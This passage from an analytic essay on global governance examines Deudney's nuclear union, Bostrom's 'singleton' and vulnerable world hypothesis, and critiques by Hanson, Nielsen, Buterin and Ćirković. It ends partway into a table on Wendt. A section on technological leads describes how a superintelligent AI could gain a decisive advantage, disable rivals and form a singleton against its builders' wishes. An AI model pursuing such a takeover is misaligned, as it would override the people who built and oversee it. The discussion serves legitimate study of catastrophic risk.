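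But progress made in small steps can also be reversed. Deudney acknowledges that much of the arms control achieved by the end of the Cold War has since been undone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. He blames governments for failing to persist and thinks that arms control worked while they kept it up. He may be right, but a scheme that relies on states to restrain one another has to survive governments that lose interest. Deudney once thought that the use of a nuclear weapon might shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he feared that it would lead to more arms racing and more nuclear use.

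### A world government or an alternative to one?

Deudney has described his proposal both as a world government and as something less than a world state. *Bounding Power* calls for a "world federal government", and its publisher summarises its claim as "mutually restraining world government is now necessary for security". In 2016 he still spoke of "authoritative government", while insisting that it need not be a state. The 2024 chapter replaces "federal" with "confederal" and rejects anything like a world state.

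The change is partly substantive. The interviewer in 2016 mentioned an arrangement from *Bounding Power* in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under agreed conditions. An agency that could refuse the codes to a great power would have real authority over it, which would make the agency close to a limited-purpose world government. On this reading, Deudney agrees that a world government is necessary and disputes only what form it must take.

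The 2024 union is better described as an alternative to a world state. It has common laws and courts, but its members enforce the laws themselves, and any of them can leave. Members would stay mainly because, if they left, the others could rebuild their weapons. If such a union could keep the great powers from nuclear war, Craig would be wrong that only a world state can do so.

How close the union comes to being a government depends a good deal on its terms of withdrawal, which Deudney does not specify. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice in 1993. A nuclear union with a three-month notice period would be little more than a treaty. If a departing member had to wait five years, with monitors at its guarded site throughout,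 the union would have much more authority over it, and the other members would need some way to enforce the wait.

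## Bostrom's singleton

Deudney's union is hard to classify because it has common laws and courts but no ruler. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, whatever form that order takes. In *What is a Singleton?*, he says this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

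LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* includes both of these powers in its definition. They sound like the powers of a state, but Bostrom's examples are not all states. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would also count those values, together with the people who held them, as an "agency".

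Bostrom's strangest example is a moral code that enforces itself. The code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. When few people follow it, joining brings little benefit. Once most people do, staying outside becomes a disadvantage, so the rest join out of self-interest. If people can monitor and enforce the code well enough, and it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, Bostrom calls the result a singleton, even though nobody is in charge.

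According to Bostrom, all singletons share "one essential property", the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to, as in an arms race. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) makes this ability the defining characteristic, so that a singleton is any form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. His examples include strong global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement.

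The two statements differ logically. Under the 2014 wording, anything able to solve coordination problems is a singleton, which doesn't follow from the claim that every singleton can solve them.

### Five hard cases

The two powers and the ability to solve coordination problems do not always go together.

| Order | Can it prevent any threat to its supremacy? | Does it control taxation and territory? | Can it solve global coordination problems? |
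|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Yes, unless a member has hidden weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty banning one technology, which everyone keeps | No | No | One of them |
| Concert that never splits | Against outsiders, but perhaps not against a member | Only while the members agree | Yes, while the members agree |
| Dominant power that leaves others alone | Yes | It could | It could, but it doesn't try |
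| Union of mutual restraint | No, because members can leave | No | Those that concern weapons |

A world state is the most obvious candidate for a singleton, but even a world state might not qualify, because a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world state that could not disarm a member with five hidden warheads would lack that power. Bostrom also says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. By the same reasoning, Einstein's 1947 plan for a world government without the Soviet Union would not have produced a singleton.

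Suppose that every state signs a ban on one engineered pathogen and keeps it for two hundred years. The treaty sets up no body that can levy taxes or move borders, and any signatory could leave, so it has neither power. It also fails the 2014 definition, because it solves only one problem. Some people would stretch the word "singleton" to cover it. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Diego Caleiro suggested that a singleton could specialize in holding back harmful evolutionary pressures and do nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that he wasn't even sure what that would mean.

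*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) lists "a stable alliance of leading powers" as a possible singleton. This doesn't settle whether a concert is one, because the alliance it describes is much tighter than a concert, whose members stay sovereign. The alliance's members are advanced beings who may have used mind-scanning to commit themselves to it permanently. It enforces basic laws on them and regulates its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. The members of a concert might never split, either because none of them can leave or because their interests always happen to coincide. Only in the first case can the concert prevent threats to its own existence, and an observer might be unable to tell the two cases apart even after a century.

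Bostrom defines a singleton by what it is able to do, so a dominant power that never interferes still counts as one. He says that a singleton run by a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life. But if the dominant power doesn't interfere, two other states could race to build a pathogen. A singleton is therefore not enough to ensure restraint, because it must also want restraint. A country that could become supreme only by winning a war is not yet a singleton. Bostrom says only that the United States might have been able to create one during its nuclear monopoly.

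Deudney's union lacks both powers. Its members can leave, and its common rules cover weapons and the officials who control them, not taxes or borders. But it looks a lot like the self-enforcing code and the norms with "provisions for their own enforcement" in the 2014 definition. Deudney rejects a world state, but if his union worked and its members went on to settle their other major disputes in the same way, Bostrom could call it a singleton.

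### Two readings of one claim

The term "singleton" can be read narrowly, as something that must have both powers, or widely, as anything that reliably solves global coordination problems. The EA Forum's entry on the term is close to the wide reading, since it requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

On the wide reading of "singleton", the claim that restraint requires one is close to true by definition. If every state has a reason to build a weapon and all of them reliably refrain, something must be solving their coordination problem, and whatever solves it counts as a singleton. The exceptions are cases with no coordination problem, such as a weapon that nobody wants. On this reading, the claim doesn't support world government, because a treaty or a union of mutual restraint would satisfy it equally well.

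On the narrow reading, the claim is that no treaty, concert or union can restrain states without a supreme agency above them. This is a substantive political claim that may be false. Craig makes roughly this claim about nuclear weapons, and Deudney denies it.

An argument can start on one reading and finish on the other:

1. If states reliably give up a dangerous technology that each has a reason to build, something has solved a global coordination problem.
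2. Whatever solves global coordination problems is a singleton.
3. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, and it controls taxation and territory.
4. So restraint requires a supreme agency with those powers.

The second step is true only on the wide reading and the third only on the narrow one, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom imagines future minds that can copy themselves. Minds that do nothing but work multiply faster than minds that make time for friendship or music, and eventually crowd them out. One country could tax the first kind to protect the second, but it would then lose ground to countries that did not. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process. The same reasoning applies to a state that gives up a useful but dangerous technology while its rivals keep it.

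This is a good argument that restraint has to bind every serious competitor. It does not show that a single agency has to impose that restraint, because a self-enforcing code would also work. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton, so his conclusion stands, but only in the wide sense of "singleton". He also says that a singleton need not be a world government, but a reader who remembers only that "a singleton is necessary" could easily conclude that a world government is necessary.

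Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the point more carefully in a debate prompted by Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008). He wrote that any satisfactory future seems to need, "if not a singleton", certain stable global properties, but he did not specify who must produce them.

Bostrom could reply that the two readings converge. An order able to solve all the major coordination problems would have to settle who pays for common needs and who owns what, which comes close to controlling taxation and territory. It would also have to deal with attempts to overthrow it. This is plausible, and it might explain why the 2014 definition doesn't mention the two powers. But stopping one technology requires solving only one coordination problem. States have phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, for example, without ending war.

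*Superintelligence* also contains a version of the narrow claim that doesn't depend on the definition. Bostrom accepts that the ability to detect violations is sometimes enough to make a treaty possible. But if the threat of others withdrawing wouldn't deter cheating, for instance because a cheater would gain so much that it would no longer care how they responded, the parties need an enforcer able to defeat one or several of them. When the treaty concerns the vital security of rival states, he says, such an enforcer "would in effect need to constitute a singleton".

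This seems right. A force that can beat any state could also tax any state, whatever the terms of its charter. But the claim applies only to technologies that make breakout decisive, and that depends on how long the cheat's lead lasts and what the cheat can do with it. The consultants of 1946 thought that early warning could keep the lead too short to be decisive.

### Advantages and drawbacks

Bostrom lists four dangers that a singleton could avert. The first is arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. The second is a race to colonise space, which, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, would use up much of what the colonists were racing for. The third is extreme inequality, in which one state or small group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The fourth is evolution towards outcomes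 like the one described in his 2004 paper.

Bostrom weighs these advantages against the danger of a bad singleton, which would have no neighbours to overtake it or take in its refugees. Some singletons would also add costly layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force against powerful opponents could be disastrous, though he notes that trying to prevent one can also do harm.

A singleton in the wide sense, meaning any order that solves global coordination problems, would end arms races. Bureaucracy and the danger of conquest are mostly drawbacks of singletons in the narrow sense, such as a world state or a single dominant power. People have some idea of how to attempt those, but nobody knows how to create a self-enforcing moral code, which would involve little of either drawback. A fair comparison has to weigh the advantages and drawbacks of the same kind of singleton.

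### How a technological lead could create a singleton

A singleton could also arise without any agreement. In his earlier paper, Bostrom suggests that whoever gained a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, or in building machines atom by atom, could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence*, he calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination, and considers how large a head start would produce it.

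Suppose a project needs a year to take an AI from human level to strong superintelligence, far beyond any human mind. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more months to finish. A second project starts six months behind. The leader has strong superintelligence at month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. A modest six-month lead has become decisive because progress sped up at the end. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable its competitors and make its control permanent.

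Yudkowsky defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to leave somebody with the option of becoming a singleton, whatever that person intended. A company that only wanted to beat a competitor might end up with that option.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a group of people with the power to form a singleton might not use it. Few people would stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and many have moral rules against seizing power. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later shut out the remaining 25, so all of them may prefer to leave the rules alone. But a superintelligent machine acting as a single agent would have no conspirators to fear, and it might not share the human dislike of large gambles. It could therefore form the singleton itself, against the wishes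 of the people who built it.

As a country's lead grows, it can also use force with less bloodshed. In the 1940s the United States would have had to fight a terrible war to impose its rule. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and he thinks such a country would find a first strike much more tempting.

*Superintelligence* adds that a singleton could form later, even if several superintelligent powers emerged together. Research might by then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so a lead of a few days could let one power finish the next great invention before its rivals. Deterrence might also fail, since digital minds could restore their dead from backups. But if spying sped up as much as research, the laggards would keep pace.

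Christiano doubted that AI would give anyone a decisive lead without a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. In a discussion hosted by Katja Grace, he pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still produce only a modest share of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant company than to submit to it. The largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump. They would still have to prevent the states they operate in from seizing their gains.

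Hanson worried that if people expect a technology to give one side everything, they may treat its development as a total war and stop cooperating, even if the expectation is wrong. An AI project that announced a plan to take over the world could start a serious conflict even if it couldn't carry the plan out. Yudkowsky accepted that expectations could be self-fulfilling for some technologies, where sharing keeps everyone close together and secrecy lets one party pull ahead. He thought AI was different, and that even after years of sharing, one more discovery could allow somebody to take over.

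Einstein warned that the alternative to a world government created by agreement is one imposed by a conqueror. If Yudkowsky is right, that warning applies again in a new form. Bostrom observes that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits of a new technology more fairly than one created by whoever developed it first. His argument, like Einstein's, holds only if someone would win outright, which depends on how abruptly AI improves and how well the leader keeps its secrets.

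## The vulnerable world hypothesis

A technological lead can create a singleton only if somebody pulls far ahead. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a danger that would arise even if nobody did. He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

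Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people give up glass and electricity, and the police raid homes to enforce the ban. In his pessimistic version, societies split into factions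 that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Few people could have known in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. The obstacle is the fissile material, not the energy. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

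1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security is at stake.
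3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, a share of the population more than twice that killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the damage would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a world government.

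Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not doomed, because the world could leave the default condition in time.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people who want destruction and can easily cause it | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing, and also global governance if some states won't police |
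| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, with strong reasons to act | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people, each doing slight damage for private gain | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, usually with ordinary regulation inside each state |
| 0 | Nobody on purpose | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Neither, though more caution beforehand might help |

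Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bomb of a few kilotonnes. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the world would still lose about 80 cities. With the pathogen, even if the police had a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each of 8,000 attempts, there would be a 55 per cent chance that they missed at least one. A single state that failed to watch its population could endanger everyone,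 so this case calls for both remedies.

Reducing the number of people who want destruction would help less than one might expect. Bostrom assumes that a new weapon is roughly equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore span about four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in about 7 or 8 per cent of cases. Bostrom estimates 5 or 10 per cent.

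The example of Type 2a comes from the Cold War. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards striking first in a crisis. Both superpowers then acquired forces that could survive an attack, above all missiles on submarines that the other side could not find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each side might then have struck first because it feared that the other would. Better policing at home doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people.

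Bostrom illustrates Type 2b with a world that warms by 15 or 20°C because its climate is far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours. He also imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. If the threshold were 1 per cent, making people twice as altruistic would raise it to 2 per cent, which would help only if the saving fell between the two. But emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so preventing the damage doesn't require watching everyone all the time.

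Type 0 covers plain bad luck. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. If they had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first, Bostrom would count any resulting disaster as Type 2a, because rivalry would have led them to accept the risk.

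### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficiently reliable policing might look like. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software analyses the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an official can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

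If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But that $140 would have to pay for a lot of human judgement. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officials would have more than 20 million false alarms to check every day.

As safeguards, Bostrom suggests blurring faces until an investigator needs them and requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system operates. Nielsen goes further and asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect existing liberties while detecting catastrophic plots. He is struck that technology companies have done so little harm to individuals with data far richer than the East German secret police ever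 had. He is also encouraged that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious improvements to try. But companies cannot arrest anyone, so their record is weak evidence of how a police force would use the same data, and Nielsen does not offer a design.

### What the argument supports

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He reaches no overall verdict because he leaves aside most of the opposing considerations. To see how much they matter, suppose the hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true, devastation is certain if it is, and the remedy always works. Under the earlier inequality, with the same invented values (*D* = 100, *T* = 80, *C* = 5), the remedy is worth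 having only if it adds less than about 6 percentage points to the chance of a global tyranny.

The global capacity Bostrom argues for would only have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and regulate technologies that might be black balls. Its methods need not be fully legitimate. Strong multilateral institutions or one dominant power could supply it, so the argument calls for a singleton only in the wide sense of an order that can solve the gravest coordination problems.

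For the pathogen, though, such a body would have to make every state watch its own citizens, including states whose constitutions protect privacy. The 1946 plans never gave their Authority power over how a country policed its own people.

Bostrom also makes the global half of the remedy sound easier than it is. He writes that with effective global governance the solution to a Type 2a vulnerability "becomes trivial", because the governing institution can forbid states to use the weapon. That is true only because he defines effective governance as the ability to make such a ban work. He suggests intrusive inspections, or a nuclear arsenal for the institution, but the earlier case of the five hidden warheads shows how either could fail.

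### Acting before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that if we wait until a black ball comes into view, there may not be time to act. Both superpowers knew about the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, and disarming would have saved them some of the more than ten trillion dollars that the arms race cost, yet after decades of effort they had agreed on only limited reductions. Governments need time to understand a problem, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

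Governments might also get very little warning. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper and a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have hours or days to respond, but a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

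The argument from timing is strongest for Type 1, where the first misuse could soon follow the discovery, and weaker for Type 2b, where the damage accumulates. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. This was an easy case because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach, but states did act quickly without a standing world authority.

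Building early also means living with the surveillance system's dangers, even though a black ball may never be drawn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of drawing one is 0.2 per cent a year and the chance that somebody seizes the system and uses it to rule is 0.5 per cent a year. Over fifty years, the chance of a black ball is about 10 per cent and the chance of a seizure is about 22 per cent. Devastation might be much worse than tyranny, but the case for building early still depends on the chance of a seizure, which Bostrom does not estimate.

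### Is there a black ball?

Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, but said he had not yet seen a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapons' lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

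This is good evidence against a steady drift towards Type 1. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since no one could have predicted Hiroshima from data on explosives up to 1932. The rise in the lethality of the heaviest weapons matters for Type 2a, because states can afford the large teams that those weapons need.

Nielsen argues that a world could be vulnerable in a way that would seem implausible until somebody understood the chemistry. As an example, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the sand catches fire and keeps burning, because magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example. He also disputes the idea that any easy way to cause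 ruin would already have occurred by chance. He argues that chance produces new arrangements of matter very slowly, whereas a person who understands a substance can search directly for the dangerous ones.

The magnesium planet example shows how a black ball could stay hidden, but not how likely one is. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every technology that people might invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which a technology that makes ruin nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely to appear. He thinks most scientists and engineers assume this without arguing for it.

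The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that people need not draw blindly from the urn, because every technology builds on others in ways that researchers can map. They could use the map to find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this by allowing that some balls may have a telltale texture, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. Ćirković's map would help with that and would be especially useful against Type 0 vulnerabilities. But the apocalyptic residual could also use it to find black balls, so somebody would have to keep it secret or stop people from using it, which would again require policing.

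Hanson also complains that Bostrom says little about the harms of governance, which Bostrom thinks people already know well. Hanson answers that anyone who searches the distant future for new benefits of governance should search for new harms too. He cites the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law, since one can invent extreme scenarios that favour less governance as easily as ones that favour more. Bostrom can reply that he claims to present only the benefits, but then a reader who accepts his whole argument still doesn't know whether to want more governance.

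### Dangers that policing would not remove

States have killed far more people than lone fanatics have, often within their own borders. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people, about 1 per cent of the world's population. A government that made everyone wear a freedom tag could do such things with less fear of revolt. It would also have reasons to suppress any invention that threatened its hold on power and to develop weapons that secured it. And it might not use its power against the dangers that justified it, just as many states now subsidise fossil fuels.

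No state's crimes against its own people have come near the 15 per cent threshold, so the historical record doesn't establish that states are the greater danger in Bostrom's sense. But his own definitions strengthen the objection. He counts institutional designs and methods of organisation as technologies, so the panopticon is itself a ball from the urn. In a note, he describes a special case of Type 2a in which a centralised AI police force would let rulers kill much of their own population. He doubts that rulers would usually have reason to do this, because the same police would keep them safely in power anyway.

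Surveillance might also increase the number of people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes radicalise some of their victims, and he names the effect after Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence for how common such people are. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving the number of such people, doubling it would cause a catastrophe in only about 7 or 8 per cent more cases. Mistreating people is bad policy, but it would not by itself defeat a surveillance system that caught nearly everyone.

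David Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, adds a danger that involves no black ball. White and grey balls could accumulate until civilisation depends on so many connected systems that one failure brings down the rest. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

If fifty parts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 39 per cent. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from neighbours when something broke. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers. After the 2011 tsunami, carmakers learned that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single Japanese factory, which had shut down.

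If each of the fifty parts has a spare that fails independently, the chance of failure drops from 39 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks resilient in this way, but he worries that companies will buy too few backups, because a company that fails bears only part of the damage, and that supposedly separate systems will share a hidden weakness. Better policing and gentler motives would not help with either problem. He recommends research into resilient technology and thinks global governance could also help, though an authority that imposed one standard on everybody could create the shared weakness he fears.

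### Defence instead of control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes changing the technology while leaving power dispersed. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for speeding up inventions that make defence easier than attack, as long as they do not give a central authority more power. He discusses Bostrom's freedom tag and objects that the danger often comes from central authorities themselves. He says that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

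His example is a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from public instructions. The outbreak dies out even though only 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters cut that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of infected people then stay home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6, so the disease dies out.

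If defence could always keep up like this, devastation would not be extremely likely even in the default condition, and the vulnerable world hypothesis would be false. Bostrom replies that some protective technologies could be far harder to develop than the weapons they guard against, and that there may never be a good defence against nuclear explosions. Nielsen adds that markets undersupply defence because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, a problem he says neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

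Some people would go further and speed up all research, to shorten the time between discovering a dangerous technology and finding a defence against it. If a black ball carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of disaster until someone finds a defence, the total risk is 33 per cent over twenty years and 18 per cent over ten. But faster research also brings the black ball sooner and gives governments less time to prepare.

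Technology can also remove a Type 2a vulnerability, as Bostrom's account of the Cold War shows. Missile submarines greatly weakened the incentive to strike first that drives his "safe first strike" scenario, although the danger of war remained. The superpowers could build them without trusting each other or submitting to global governance. This was partly luck, because the sea happens to be a good place to hide.

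### One known technology

Bostrom's strongest claims concern a general ability to survive whatever comes out of the urn, which is much harder to achieve than stopping one technology that people already understand. If ten black balls lie ahead and governments have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, they have only a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten. A government also cannot know which materials to guard or whom to watch when the dangers are unknown, so it would have to be able to watch everyone.

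One way to control a known technology is to restrict a step that few people can skip. Bostrom recommends several measures of this kind. Laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning machines that make it. Employers could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous pathogens. Researchers could avoid working on laser enrichment of uranium, which might make bomb material easier to produce in a small plant. None of this requires freedom tags, although a supplier in a country that refused to take part could undo much of it.

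He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not last. Even so, stopping a particular technology does not necessarily require a world authority. That depends on how many people can make it, how visible the work is, and how much a state would gain by cheating. Nor would stopping one technology show that the world was safe from the next.

Buterin accepts central control in one such case. If liability laws proved too weak to deal with dangerous AI, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover all of these chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one country over another. Consumer devices would be exempt. Each body could veto the use of the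 chips, but none would have to monitor people's homes. Someone would still have to stop a great power from making chips that run without the approval.

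## Arguments that a world state is inevitable, and that it is unattainable

Bostrom thinks the world may need much stronger global governance, and in *What is a Singleton?* he calls it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt goes further and argues that a world state will emerge whether or not anyone intends it. Niebuhr and Morgenthau, by contrast, thought nobody could build one in the world they knew. These forecasts leave open whether civilisation needs a world state to survive.

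### Wendt's form of explanation

Social scientists usually explain an event by what came before it. Wendt offers a teleological explanation, which refers to the end towards which a process moves. A house exists because workmen put bricks together according to a plan, but also because somebody wanted a house. Modern science mostly stopped treating ends as causes, but Wendt thinks they are still needed to explain how something develops, even when nobody has the end in mind. A dog embryo doesn't try to become an adult dog, but a biologist who didn't know what an adult dog looked like couldn't fully explain how the embryo grows.

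Wendt denies that this means the future causes the present. In his account, people with limited aims produce patterns that none of them chose. He cites Schelling's model of a white neighbourhood, in which a few white families leave when the first black family arrives and a few more leave when the second does. Eventually all the white families have gone, though hardly any of them objected to a mixed neighbourhood. The rules of the larger system then determine which patterns can last. An unstable pattern gives way to another until the system reaches one that sustains itself. Wendt argues that in world politics only a world state would sustain itself.

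Kant made an early version of this argument in 1784. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that repeated wars would drive states into a federation, which he called the "inevitable outcome" of history. Wendt thinks the same pressures will lead beyond a federation to a world state.

Wendt himself notes that an embryo becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. By the same comparison, a world state is inevitable only if nothing destroys the system of states first, so a nuclear war that ended civilisation would not contradict the theory.

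### War and recognition

One of the two forces in Wendt's theory is the growing destructiveness of war. States under anarchy cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they arm. A better weapon may win a war, and other states must copy it or risk defeat. As weapons become more destructive, small territories become harder to defend. Wendt takes this link between weapons and the size of states from Deudney. Deudney treats new technology as coming from outside the system of states and so calls integration only probable, whereas Wendt argues that anarchy itself produces the weapons.

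Wendt doesn't think this force is enough. Kavka had pointed out that nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. Wendt therefore adds the struggle for recognition, an idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People want others to accept them as persons with rights, and they sometimes risk their lives for it. Unequal recognition doesn't last, because those who lack it resist. It also gives the dominant side little satisfaction, since a master gains nothing from the respect of a slave he considers worthless. But when two groups accept each other as equals, they begin to think of themselves as "we".

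Wendt distinguishes equal legal standing, which he calls thin recognition, from respect for what makes a group special, such as being a great power or God's chosen people. He argues that people will always compete for this respect, and that a world state would only have to guarantee thin recognition and keep the competition peaceful. According to Wendt, sovereign states cannot guarantee even thin recognition, because each keeps the right to decide that some foreigners are enemies and to kill them.

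### The five stages

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since each treats the others as enemies | Conquered peoples revolt, or equals wear each other out and agree to recognise one another |
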